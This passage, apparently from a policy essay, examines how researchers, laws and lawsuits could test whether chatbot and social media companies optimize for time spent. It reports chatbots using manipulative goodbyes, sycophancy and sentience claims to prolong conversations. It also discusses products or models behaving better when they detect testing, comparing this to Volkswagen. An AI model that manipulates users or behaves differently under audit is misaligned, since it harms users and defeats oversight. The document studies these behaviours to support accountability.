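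In a later experiment, the same tactics made people say they were more likely to stop using the app. So a company that chose versions by session length would tend to keep these lines, while one that chose them by return rate over several months might drop them. If the goodbyes are evidence that a company optimized for any metric, that metric is time spent.

### Logs from real users

Scripted tests use invented users, who usually have a new account and no history. In data donation, people give researchers their own chat logs. The logs show months of use, with the chatbot's memory switched on and whichever version the company was serving that day. *When Chatbots Accommodate* found that GPT-4.1 asked people fewer follow-up questions over four weeks, a drift that an audit using fixed prompts could not detect.

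*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. An AI model labelled the 391,562 messages using 28 categories, and the researchers checked a sample of 560. They estimated how much longer a conversation continued after each kind of message, allowing for how far along it already was. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient.

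This finding is only weak evidence against the companies' claims that they do not optimize for time spent, although Moore and colleagues contrast the two. Someone who is infatuated with a chatbot will both prompt romantic replies and stay for hours, whatever the company was trying to achieve. The study also recruited people who believed a chatbot had harmed them, many of them through a support group, so the participants were far from typical.

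A more convincing study would recruit ordinary users before an update and follow them through it. If the same people's conversations became longer in the week a new version arrived, a change in the users would be a less likely cause. Such a panel might detect a large jump in conversation length, but detecting small changes in return rate takes far bigger samples.

### The Twitter feed audit

Social media researchers have combined donated data with a good baseline, which chatbot audits usually lack. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. For the baseline, the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants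 rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

Overall, people liked the ranked tweets only slightly better than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings normally vary). They liked the ranked feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked tweets were also angrier and more hostile to political opponents. Yet Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so at least for political tweets, more time spent did not mean that people were seeing what they said they wanted. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only one point in time.

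This audit was easier than an audit of ChatGPT for two reasons. Users could switch to a chronological feed, so Milli and colleagues could see what the ranking added. The researchers also knew what the ranking was optimized for. As of April 2023, it worked by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. Chatbot auditors have to infer an unknown optimization target from its effects.

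Chatbot researchers could borrow part of the method by making their own baseline. They might show people the same answer with and without its closing hook, and ask a day later which they would rather have received. This would separate hooks that people welcome from those that only keep them talking, but it wouldn't reveal why the company's chatbot uses hooks.

### From behaviour to target

If an audit finds that a chatbot often tries to prolong conversations, the company may be rewarding long conversations in training or choosing which versions to launch by how often users return. But the model may also have learned the habit from human writing, since people often say things like "leaving already?" Many companion apps offer fictional characters for role-play, and a character who grabs the user's arm to stop them leaving is behaving much like one in a romance novel. The people who rate answers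 for training may also prefer the ones that end with a friendly offer.

De Freitas and colleagues lean towards thinking the manipulation is deliberate. They correctly predicted that Flourish would not manipulate people who said goodbye, and took this as support for the view that a company's intentions shape its app. But one app is limited evidence, since it may differ from the others in its underlying model or its instructions. The result does show that the behavior is avoidable, so a company that knows about it and leaves it in place can't keep blaming human writing.

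Behaviour can cast doubt on a denial more easily than it can confirm one. Take an observer who thinks it equally likely that a company does or doesn't optimize for time spent. Suppose that 20% of companies that do so end up with a chatbot that holds back part of an answer to keep people talking, compared with 2% of companies that don't. (These numbers are invented.) If the observer sees this behaviour, the probability that the company optimizes for time rises from 50% to

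0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02) ≈ 91%

If a thorough audit doesn't find it, the probability falls only to

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.98) ≈ 45%

because most companies that optimize for time would do it in some other way, such as with notifications.

Common habits are weaker evidence. If 90% of the first group and 70% of the second have chatbots that end their answers with a question, seeing a chatbot do so raises the observer's estimate of the probability that its company is in the first group from 50% to only 56%. Never seeing it do so would in principle be more informative, lowering the estimate to 25%, but a company can easily remove a habit that it knows auditors look for.

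Auditors can make innocent explanations less likely by looking for behaviour that changes in line with the company's commercial interests. If a chatbot became clingier with people who had mentioned cancelling their subscriptions, for example, imitation of human writing would not explain it. But the test would not show whether the cause was training, launch decisions or the app's written instructions. To find out, auditors would need company records or, for training alone, access to the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

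Claims about how a product behaves are much easier to test than claims about what it is optimized for. In *Do AI Chatbot Firms Practice What They Preach?* (2025), Moreno and Aaronson compared ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok with their makers' stated principles and reported significant gaps. OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers is also a claim about behaviour. Researchers could ask the same shopping questions many times before and after a brand starts advertising, and count how often ChatGPT recommends it. They would also need to track similar brands that had not started advertising, in case an update changed the recommendations for all brands. Comparing free accounts with expensive ad-free ones would be less reliable, because the plans may differ in more than ads.

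### When the tested product is not the one people use

Most researchers test models through the API because it is quick and cheap, but most people use the app. Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to both and found that the apps scored 3.4 percentage points lower on average across nine benchmarks. On the sycophancy test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was more sycophantic in the app, with a gap of 28.4 points. For five systems, the researchers tried to reproduce the app's behaviour by adding publicly circulated versions of its system prompt, but this did not close the gap in scores.

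Auditors can't apply a standard correction to API results, because the API behaves worse than the app or website in some cases and better in others. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much bad behaviour from ChatGPT-4o through the API as on the website, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website. Steel and colleagues found the ChatGPT app safer than the API but could not say why, because the app was mostly serving a smaller model than the one they had tested through the API. Testing the app directly is better but slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours, and warn that companies' terms of service may restrict automated testing.

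Results also go out of date quickly. In August 2025, the API version of ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good on the Spiral-Bench openings. By early October, under the same name, it showed far more good behaviour than bad. An August audit would have been useless for checking a claim made in October. Companies also run A/B tests, so two auditors may be testing different versions on the same day.

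A company could make its product behave well only when someone is testing it, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. The cars' software detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions with portable instruments while driving the cars on ordinary roads. Their measurements could not show the cause, and Volkswagen offered technical excuses for more than a year. It admitted to the software in September 2015, after US regulators threatened not to approve its next models.

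Chatbots likewise mostly scored better through the API, where researchers usually test them, than in the app. But a cheaper model or different settings in the app would explain the gap as well as cheating would, and ChatGPT-4o scored better in the app. A company that wanted to cheat could look for new accounts that send well-known test prompts. A model may also respond to signs that it is being tested, even if nobody intended it to. Auditors can guard against both by using established accounts, realistic messages and unpublished tests. Donated logs are the closest equivalent to the road test, because they record what the chatbot did when no auditor was involved. If they contained many more hooks than scripted tests of the same version, the company would need to explain the difference.

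## What the law makes companies disclose

A behavioural audit shows what a chatbot does, but auditors can only guess at its maker's reasons. Laws in a few places require the company to state them. The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI models and systems, requires some developers to write down what a model is "designed to optimise for". The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, gives regulators and researchers ways to request more information. In the United States, the rules come from individual states and from securities law. Under the rules that come closest to requiring companies to disclose an optimization target, companies mostly report to a regulator in confidence.

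| Rule | What the company must provide | Who receives it | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex XI | "what the model is designed to optimise for" | EU and national authorities, on request | No |
| AI Act, Annex IV | "what the system is designed to optimise for", if the system is high-risk | National authorities, on request | No |
| DSA, Article 27 | Main parameters of recommender systems | Users | Yes |
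| DSA, Article 40(3) | An explanation of "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of algorithms | EU or national regulator, on request | No |
| DSA, Article 40(4) | Data for research on systemic risks | Approved researchers | Findings only |
| Minnesota, section 325M.33 | Ranking methods, usage statistics and experiment results | Everyone | Yes, if the state enforces it |
| California, SB 243 | Number of referrals to crisis services | A state health office | Yes |
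| US securities law | Facts that matter to investors | Investors | Yes |

### The AI Act

Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists the documentation that developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, must keep. It covers how they trained the model, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimize for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". Under Article 53, developers must keep this documentation up to date and give it on request to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises these models) or a national authority. Officials must protect any trade secrets in it. Businesses that build on a model receive a shorter set of documents, which need not mention optimization. The public gets a summary of the training data.

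The wording fits a model better than it fits a product. A developer could truthfully answer that it trained its model to predict text and then to give responses that people rate highly. If it also chooses between finished versions by return rate, the phrase about optimization does not clearly require it to say so. Article 53 also requires documentation of testing and evaluation results. An official could argue that this includes an A/B test before launch, though a company's lawyers would probably disagree.

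Annex IV applies to complete systems, so it would suit a chatbot's launch process better. But it covers only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, and an ordinary chatbot is not one.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand the documentation and further information, and it can evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to source code. It can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for incorrect or misleading answers, so a company risks more by misleading the Commission than by misleading readers of a blog post. Developers of models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could compare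 a company's confidential answer with its public denial, but the Act doesn't require it to do so or to publish the result.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

Article 27 of the DSA comes closest in EU law to requiring a public statement of an optimization target. Online platforms must explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, why their recommender systems suggest particular items. The explanation must include the most significant criteria and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters". It does not have to include numbers, so a platform can say that it favours posts a user is likely to interact with without disclosing whether a reply counts twice or thirty times as much as a like.

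ChatGPT probably falls outside Article 27, which applies to online platforms, meaning services that store and spread what their users post. On August 31, 2026, the Commission instead designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which puts it in the DSA's strictest tier. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply with the tier's rules, which require it to assess the risks its service creates, submit to independent audits and give regulators and researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*.

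The 159.1 million are users of ChatGPT's search function, and most conversations with a chatbot don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the Commission did not appear to separate search from chat, and that nobody yet knows whether it will designate chat separately. They see a case for treating chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess along with those of search. If the Commission disagrees, the part of the law best suited to examining the conversations in which people confide in ChatGPT for hours could fail to cover them.

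Article 40 matters most for optimization targets because it covers testing as well as design. Article 40(3) lets the Commission or the responsible national regulator require OpenAI to explain how it tests its algorithmic systems, which would naturally include A/B tests. Article 40(4) lets researchers vetted by a national regulator apply for internal data. They must be independent of commercial interests, able to keep the data secure and willing to publish their findings free of charge. The Commission's 2025 rules for these requests list A/B test results as an example of data researchers may seek.

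The research must concern a systemic risk in the EU, and harm to mental well-being is one. A psychologist studying dependence could therefore ask how each major ChatGPT update in 2027 changed weekly minutes per user. OpenAI could object that the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it would then have to propose another way to meet the request. Even if the request succeeded, the psychologist would learn only whether minutes rose. She would also need the launch reports to learn whether a rise helped an update win approval.

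Article 40(12) entitles unvetted researchers only to data that is publicly accessible on the service, which on a social network means posts and like counts. It isn't obvious what that covers for a chatbot, whose conversations are private and whose answers don't exist until someone asks for them. If regulators decide that a chatbot's answers count as publicly accessible, the provision could help auditors whose automated queries would otherwise breach a company's terms of service.

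In December 2025 the Commission fined the social media company X €120 million under the DSA, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. But Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries divert readers from news sites. The August designation gives researchers no such access rights for Claude or the Gemini app.

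### State laws in the United States

As written, Minnesota's law requires more disclosure than Article 27. Minnesota Statutes' *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) require a platform to post on its website how it assesses the quality of content and what users have said they want to see, and how those assessments "are weighted in relation to other signals" in its ranking. The platform must also publish usage statistics, including time spent, at eight points between the 10th and the 99.9th percentile of account holders, and describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users.

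The percentiles would be useful because an average can hide the people most at risk. A chatbot's users could average about 60 minutes a week because nearly all of them use it for an hour, or because 99% use it for 42 minutes and 1% for 30 hours. The 99.9th percentile would be about an hour in the first case and 30 hours in the second.

The duty to describe experiments is narrow. A platform must report how each version affected people's viewing of, or engagement with, three kinds of content: posts that users consider high or low quality, posts that match or go against their stated preferences, and posts that break the platform's rules. It does not have to report the effect on time spent, or which version it launched and why, so a company could comply fully and still conceal that it always picks the version with longer sessions.

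The law also concerns social media platforms, and its categories make little sense for a chatbot that hosts no posts. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Snap, sued on June 30, 2025, the day before the law was due to take effect. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, agreed not to enforce it against NetChoice's members until a judge rules on the group's request for an injunction, according to MediaPost's *Minnesota Delays Enforcing Social Media 'Manipulation' Law*. State legislators have meanwhile expanded the law. From July 2027, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138* also requires platforms to explain how they estimate users' ages, and it keeps the duty to describe experiments.

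Laws written specifically for chatbots mostly deal with safety. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, found that 16 states had passed chatbot legislation in 2026 by the end of July. Most of it addresses self-harm, delusions, emotional dependence and the protection of minors. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to remind people that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires similar reminders and, every three hours, a reminder for minors to take a break. From July 2027, it will also require companies to report each year how often they have referred users to crisis services, and the state will post the figures online.

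Neither state requires companies to disclose what they optimize for, and a count of referrals is a poor substitute. The count could rise because a chatbot is upsetting more people, has more users, or has become better at detecting distress. JCOTS lists "conversation prolongation" among the design features associated with harm and recommends that Virginia require transparency, citing social media, where voluntary commitments were largely ineffective and a shortage of public data delayed intervention.

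### The First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution constrains American legislators who want more disclosure, because it limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts apply the same limits to companies' speech, with an exception for commerce. Since *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case, states have been able to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a product or service if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Outside that exception, courts usually apply strict scrutiny to compelled speech, which laws seldom survive. The state must show that it has a compelling interest and has chosen the least restrictive way to serve it.

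A California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The state argued that these were facts about a company's service. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the reports were not commercial speech because they would make companies express opinions on contested political subjects, and that this part of the law would probably fail strict scrutiny. California later settled with X and agreed not to enforce that part.

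Judges have since applied similar reasoning to other disclosures. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025) reports that in November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado requirement that platforms tell minors about the health effects of social media. The judge applied strict scrutiny, according to Mealey's' *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute* (2025). NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) began a separate challenge to Minnesota's warning labels. The state argues that labels regulate commercial speech and so need less justification, according to MLex's *Minnesota moves to dismiss amended US court challenge to social media warnings* (2026).

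Requiring companies to answer a question such as "Did longer use count in favour of this launch?" looks safer than either kind of law, because the answer is a fact about the company's own conduct and commits it to no view on hate speech or public health. But judges can block factual disclosures too. In December 2024 Judge Edward Davila blocked a part of California's law on addictive feeds that would have made platforms publish how many minors use them, because he could not see how publishing the number would reduce harm. In August 2026 he let the state go on enforcing other parts of that law against TikTok, Meta and YouTube (Davila 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). States may therefore find it easier to restrict an addictive design than to make a company publish statistics about it.

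In its objection to Minnesota's disclosure law, NetChoice argues that ranking posts is an editorial decision, and that the state can't force a platform to reveal its methods any more than it could force a newspaper to. An AI company could make the same argument about its reward signals, since they shape what the chatbot writes. The argument is weaker for launch decisions based on minutes of use, because a newspaper's circulation targets are not editorial judgements. A disclosure law would probably have the best chance in court if it were tied to companies' own advertising, so that only a company that publicly denies optimizing for time spent has to report the facts behind the denial. However, companies could then avoid the duty by making no promise.

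### What companies tell investors

Securities law avoids much of this difficulty because it has long required companies to disclose material facts to investors. A company that sells shares to the public in the US files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, and investors can sue over false or misleading statements in it. Since 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has advised companies that report a performance metric to define it, explain how they calculate it and describe how managers use it to run the business. A company that reported "daily active users" would be expected to disclose whether its managers use that number to run the business.

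Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000, and that employers pay an average of less than $75 a month for each person who uses Claude's enterprise version for work other than coding. It also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5.

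These measures of money and efficiency fit Anthropic's public claims fairly well, since a company that makes each task cheaper is not obviously trying to prolong it. However, spending per user complicates Anthropic's argument from incentives. Unlike subscribers on a flat fee, developers who use Claude through the API pay for the amount of text they process, so Anthropic has a financial reason to want heavier use from business customers. That is little evidence of whether it tunes the consumer app for return visits.

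The discussion of executive pay is a better place to look for staff goals. SEC rules have long required public companies to explain what they reward their top executives for, although a company can leave out exact targets if revealing them would help competitors. Some smaller and newer companies may give a shorter account, but Anthropic claims neither status on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If Anthropic paid its leaders bonuses for growth in daily users, investors would have a strong claim to know. Goals for the product managers who decide on individual features would normally stay private.

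OpenAI's messages to advertisers can be compared with what it tells users. In its August 2026 post on ad revenue, OpenAI promoted the reach of ChatGPT's free version and wrote that most campaigns now use bids based on clicks or on outcomes such as sales. An advertiser who pays per click gains nothing directly when a user chats for an extra ten minutes. So the company's strongest short-term incentive is to show ads when people are close to a purchase, rather than to keep them talking, though longer and more frequent conversations provide more of those moments. OpenAI tells users that less time can be a sign of success, and this and its statements to advertisers can both be true. A post for advertisers carries much less legal risk than a registration statement.

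Companies sometimes give investors usage figures that no rule requires, if the figures suit them. In early 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that changes to Facebook had cut time spent on it by roughly 50 million hours a day. The figure supported his claim that the company was putting well-being first. It also showed that Facebook could measure how its changes affected total time spent, but outsiders have no comparable figures for the launches that increased it.

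### Voluntary figures and published code

Companies disclose even less in voluntary reports on chatbots. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) includes a March 26 update on its US advertising trial. The company reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", low rates of people dismissing ads, and improving relevance. It used these results to justify expanding to other countries, but gave no figures and did not define the metrics or identify the comparison group.

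"No impact" can mean that a company looked carefully and found nothing, or that it could not have found much. Suppose 70% of people say they trust ChatGPT, and OpenAI surveys 2,000 users who see ads and 2,000 who don't. The standard error of the difference between the groups, which measures how far chance alone typically moves it, is

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

The survey would then miss a real fall of 2 points about seven times in ten at the usual threshold for statistical significance. With a million people in each group, the standard error would be only 0.06 points, and a fall of that size would be easy to detect. OpenAI has enough users to run the larger test. If it did, publishing the result would have strengthened its case with little effort.

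Even precise figures on trust would not test the claim about time spent, because people can trust a product and still use it more than they would like. Three former US regulators criticized another set of OpenAI figures in a piece published by Georgetown Law (2025). OpenAI had estimated what share of its users showed signs of psychosis or self-harm and how often its models responded as intended. But it chose the categories itself, did not describe its methods in detail, and warned that future measurements might not be comparable. A company that can redefine its measures each time could report progress even if its product had not improved.

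X has published something much closer to an optimization target. In spring 2023, when it was still called Twitter, it released much of the code for its recommender system, along with the weights used to combine its predictions. The system multiplied the predicted probability of each of ten kinds of engagement by a weight and added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, so a 2% chance of a reply added as much to a tweet's score (0.27) as a 54% chance of a like. Readers could see that the company valued replies, friendly or angry, far more than likes.

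But Twitter withheld the training data and the trained models that produced the probabilities, so outsiders could not reproduce a real feed. They also could not confirm that the published code was the code in use, or that the weights stayed the same after publication. When X released the code of a newer system in January 2026, it listed the actions that the system predicts, including how long someone lingers on a post, but left out the weights. As with chatbots' reward signals, the list means little without them. The ten weights published in 2023 were more useful for studying optimization targets than the thousands of lines of code released later.

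### What a useful disclosure would contain

None of these rules and reports would settle whether OpenAI optimizes ChatGPT for time spent, but each has a part worth borrowing. A disclosure that could settle it would have to include:

- a fixed definition of each usage metric, with past figures recalculated whenever the definition changes
- weekly minutes and active days per user at Minnesota's percentiles, for every quarter
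- the measured effect of each major launch on those metrics and on whether users later said the product had helped them, with margins of error
- a statement of whether the company counted longer or more frequent use in favour of the launch
- any reward signal that uses minutes, messages or return visits as an input, with its approximate weight
- any usage metric in the goals or bonuses of the people who decide on launches

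To use invented numbers, an entry in such a report might record that an update raised weekly minutes by 1.8%, give or take 0.6, and lowered the share of people who found their answers helpful by 0.4 points, and that the company released the update because it was cheaper to run. One such entry would prove little, but twenty in a row with minutes rising and helpfulness flat would be hard to reconcile with a company's denial that it optimizes for time spent. Georgetown Law also wants companies to record who authorized each release and to publish their research on how session length affects sycophancy, which would give investigators the names of those responsible and research to start from.

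Companies object that such disclosures would give away trade secrets. NetChoice (2025) argues that Minnesota's law takes its members' property without compensation. The objection has some merit for reward weights, because a competitor could copy what a company spent heavily to find. It has much less merit for percentiles of time spent or a yes-or-no statement about launches, since knowing that OpenAI ignores time spent would not help Google build a better model. Regulators could receive the weights in confidence, as they already do under the AI Act, and the public could receive the rest.

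Another objection is that bad actors would exploit the disclosures. Paul Taske, a lawyer for NetChoice, makes this point about ranking algorithms in the Minnesota Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’* (2025). This is a serious concern on social media, where spammers who know that replies count for 27 times as much as likes will write posts that provoke replies. Chatbots are less exposed because outsiders don't compete to appear in most conversations, though websites do compete to be cited in ChatGPT's search results. The companies themselves would be more likely to game the rules. If they had to report only minutes of use, they could reward messages or active days instead, so a report should cover all three.

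Companies have good privacy reasons not to publish chat logs, and researchers who receive the logs under the DSA need strict safeguards. But privacy is a weak reason to withhold statistics about a very large user base. If ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, a million of them are above the 99.9th percentile, so publishing that percentile would not identify anyone.

The burden of compliance is a stronger objection. NetChoice complains that Minnesota demands worldwide data, and a large company may run thousands of experiments a year, many of them on minor details such as the colour of a button. Minnesota's threshold of 1,000 users would cover nearly all of these. If the duty applied only to changes that a company releases to all users and that measurably alter how long or how often people use the product, companies would avoid most of the paperwork and still disclose the important launches.

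## Documents obtained through lawsuits and investigations

Lawsuits and official investigations can uncover what a company's employees wrote for each other, such as a team's goals for the next quarter or an argument about whether to launch a feature, whereas disclosure laws produce documents written for outsiders. Much of what the public knows about Meta's and TikTok's goals for how long users spend on their products comes from such lawsuits and investigations. As of early December 2026, no court case appears to have made comparable records about a major chatbot public, but several current cases could.

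### How discovery works

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff states what the company did and which laws it broke. The company usually asks the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the law would offer no remedy even if every allegation were true. If the judge agrees, the company doesn't have to hand over its files. In US federal courts the allegations must also be plausible, which is hard to show in a case about an optimization target because the best evidence is inside the company. Plaintiffs therefore rely on public statements, the product's behaviour and leaks. People suing Meta, for example, used the documents that Frances Haugen took from Facebook. A behavioural audit may still help a case avoid dismissal even if it can't establish what the company optimizes for.

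If the case goes forward, each side sends the other written requests for categories of documents. (Some state courts, including California's, let this start earlier.) The two sides then bargain over search terms and custodians, the employees whose email, chat messages and files the company will search. When they can't agree, a judge weighs the burden of a search against its likely value.

The wording of a request affects which documents a company has to produce. When the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI over a security intrusion that July, the subpoena defined "You" to cover six OpenAI entities and their employees, board members and affiliates, so that the company could not answer for one subsidiary and leave out another. Requests need to describe metrics just as carefully, because a search of xAI's files for "time spent" would miss a document that mentioned only "user active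 seconds".

Even a good search misses relevant documents. Lawyers can estimate how many by reading a random sample of the documents that the company set aside as irrelevant. For example, a company might search a million documents, hand over 40,000 as relevant and set aside 960,000. If 3 documents in a sample of 1,500 turn out to be relevant, or 0.2%, the company missed an estimated 1,900 and found roughly 95% of the relevant material. But three is a small number to extrapolate from, so the company could easily have missed twice as many, and an important launch review might be among them. The sample also can't detect documents held by employees who weren't chosen as custodians.

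Lawyers can question witnesses under oath before trial, in a deposition. An engineer may honestly answer that launches were somebody else's job, so federal rules let a plaintiff list topics and require the company to prepare a representative to speak for it. For example, a plaintiff could list every ChatGPT launch since January 16, 2026 in which OpenAI counted longer use as a benefit, and the representative would have to find out which launches those were before testifying.

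Documents that a company hands over in a lawsuit usually stay private at first. The parties normally work under a protective order, which lets the company mark documents as confidential and bars the other side from using them outside the case. Documents start to become public when lawyers attach them to motions or show them to a jury, because American courts presume that the public may read court records. The company then has to persuade the judge that a document should stay sealed, for example because it contains a trade secret, and newspapers can argue for its release.

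### What to ask for

| Record | Likely custodians | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Goal documents for teams and for the whole company | Heads of product, planning staff | Whether minutes, messages or active days were a goal, and when anyone added or dropped them |
| Experiment reports | Data scientists | Whether staff treated longer use as a gain, a cost or neither |
| Launch reviews | Product managers, executives | The reasons people gave at the time for releasing or rejecting a version |
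| Reward specifications, with past weights | Researchers who train the models | Whether any reward signal took usage as an input |
| Performance reviews and bonus criteria | Managers, personnel staff | What the company rewarded in practice, whatever its official goals were |

The requests should cover versions that the company rejected as well as those it launched. A company that rejected a popular feature because people found it too hard to stop using would have good evidence in its favour.

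Drafts of the public claim would also be worth requesting. If a data scientist had written in a comment on a draft of OpenAI's ads principles that return rates decided most launches, and someone had then chosen the words "time spent", outsiders would learn a lot about what the claim was meant to leave out. OpenAI could withhold its lawyers' legal advice about the draft, but not a data scientist's comment just because a lawyer received a copy.

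### Zuckerberg's testimony in Los Angeles

The closest precedent is a trial that began in Los Angeles in February 2026. A 20-year-old Californian, identified in court as K.G.M., accused Meta and Google of designing Instagram and YouTube in ways that addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap had already settled with her. *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reported that Meta disputed that Instagram was a substantial factor in her mental health problems and pointed to medical records that showed a turbulent home life.

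Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in 2024 that the people working on Instagram had no goals "around increasing the amount of time people spend", according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*. On February 18, K.G.M.'s lawyer, Mark Lanier, challenged that testimony by showing the jury Meta emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed to raise time spent by double-digit percentages, as Reuters reported in the Cyprus Mail. One of the 2015 emails set a goal of a 12% increase for the following year, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations*.

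Zuckerberg answered that Meta used to have goals related to time, but that at some point he had decided he didn't want teams to have specific goals for it, and Meta now tried to build something useful. If Lanier was suggesting that the testimony was inaccurate, he said, "I strongly disagree with that." His "basic assumption" was that people use valuable things more. He added that time spent is one of the few measures a company can use to compare itself with competitors, and that it would not be good for Meta in the long run if people used its apps more than they wanted to.

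The emails prove that Meta once had the kind of goal Zuckerberg was denying, but they were eight to ten years old when he spoke to Congress. How far they contradict his statement depends partly on whether he meant that Instagram had never had such goals or only that it had none in 2024. Luciano-Adams reports that most of the internal documents focusing on time spent dated from 2017 or 2018, which also fits Zuckerberg's account.

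A performance review from 2022 is harder to explain. In it, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that his primary goal was to keep the app culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens". An executive whose main goal is measured partly in time has a reason to prefer versions of the app that people use for longer. Time could therefore have been an effective target even if, as Zuckerberg could reply, Mosseri used it only to gauge relevance and the teams below him had no target for it. Investigators could check this in Instagram's goal documents and launch reviews from 2022 and 2023.

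*Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the jury found Meta and Google liable and awarded K.G.M. a total of $6 million. Meta appealed in July, according to *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (Associated Press, 2026). The jurors had to decide whether the companies were responsible for harm to one woman, and they did not rule on whether Zuckerberg had misled Congress. The documents reveal more about what Instagram was optimized for than the verdict does.

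In August 2026, another trial, in four states' case against Meta in Oakland, produced evidence about a single launch decision. George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's mental well-being team in 2022 and 2023, testified that his team had wanted to turn on a "take a break" feature automatically for younger teenagers but did not get approval. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said, referring to measures of how long and how often people use Meta's products. Meta has turned the feature on by default for teenagers since 2024. Mosseri objected that the states' lawyer was focusing on one safety feature out of many.

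Volichenko was recalling events from several years earlier, at a company he left because he felt it did not share his values. But he described a specific decision, which a launch review could confirm or contradict. If he is right, Meta rejected a safety feature because people would have used Instagram less, shortly before Zuckerberg told Congress that teams had no goals for time spent. Volichenko's account and Zuckerberg's statement could both be literally true. Meta settled with 48 states before the end of August, within days of this testimony.

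### The TikTok redactions

Some of the best evidence about TikTok became public by mistake. Fourteen attorneys general sued the company in October 2024 after obtaining internal documents in an investigation. Kentucky's office blacked out the confidential passages in its complaint but left the text underneath in the file. Reporters at Kentucky Public Radio recovered about 30 pages of material by copying the passages and pasting them into another document, and published their findings with NPR.

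One passage concerned a tool that prompts teenagers after 60 minutes of use. TikTok had presented it to parents as a way to limit screen time. In the company's own test, average use fell 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." According to the complaint, TikTok measured the tool's success partly by whether media coverage improved public trust in the platform.

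TikTok replied that the complaint "cherry-picks" misleading quotations and takes outdated documents out of context. It also pointed to its safeguards for teenagers and criticized NPR for publishing sealed material. A judge then sealed the whole complaint.

The excerpts are too short to establish what TikTok optimized for, and a fuller record might show that other staff pressed for a stronger tool. But they do suggest useful questions for an investigator to ask OpenAI and Anthropic: how each company defined success for its break reminders, how much the reminders reduced use in tests, and whether anyone rejected a more effective design because it reduced use too much.

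### The suits against OpenAI and Character.AI

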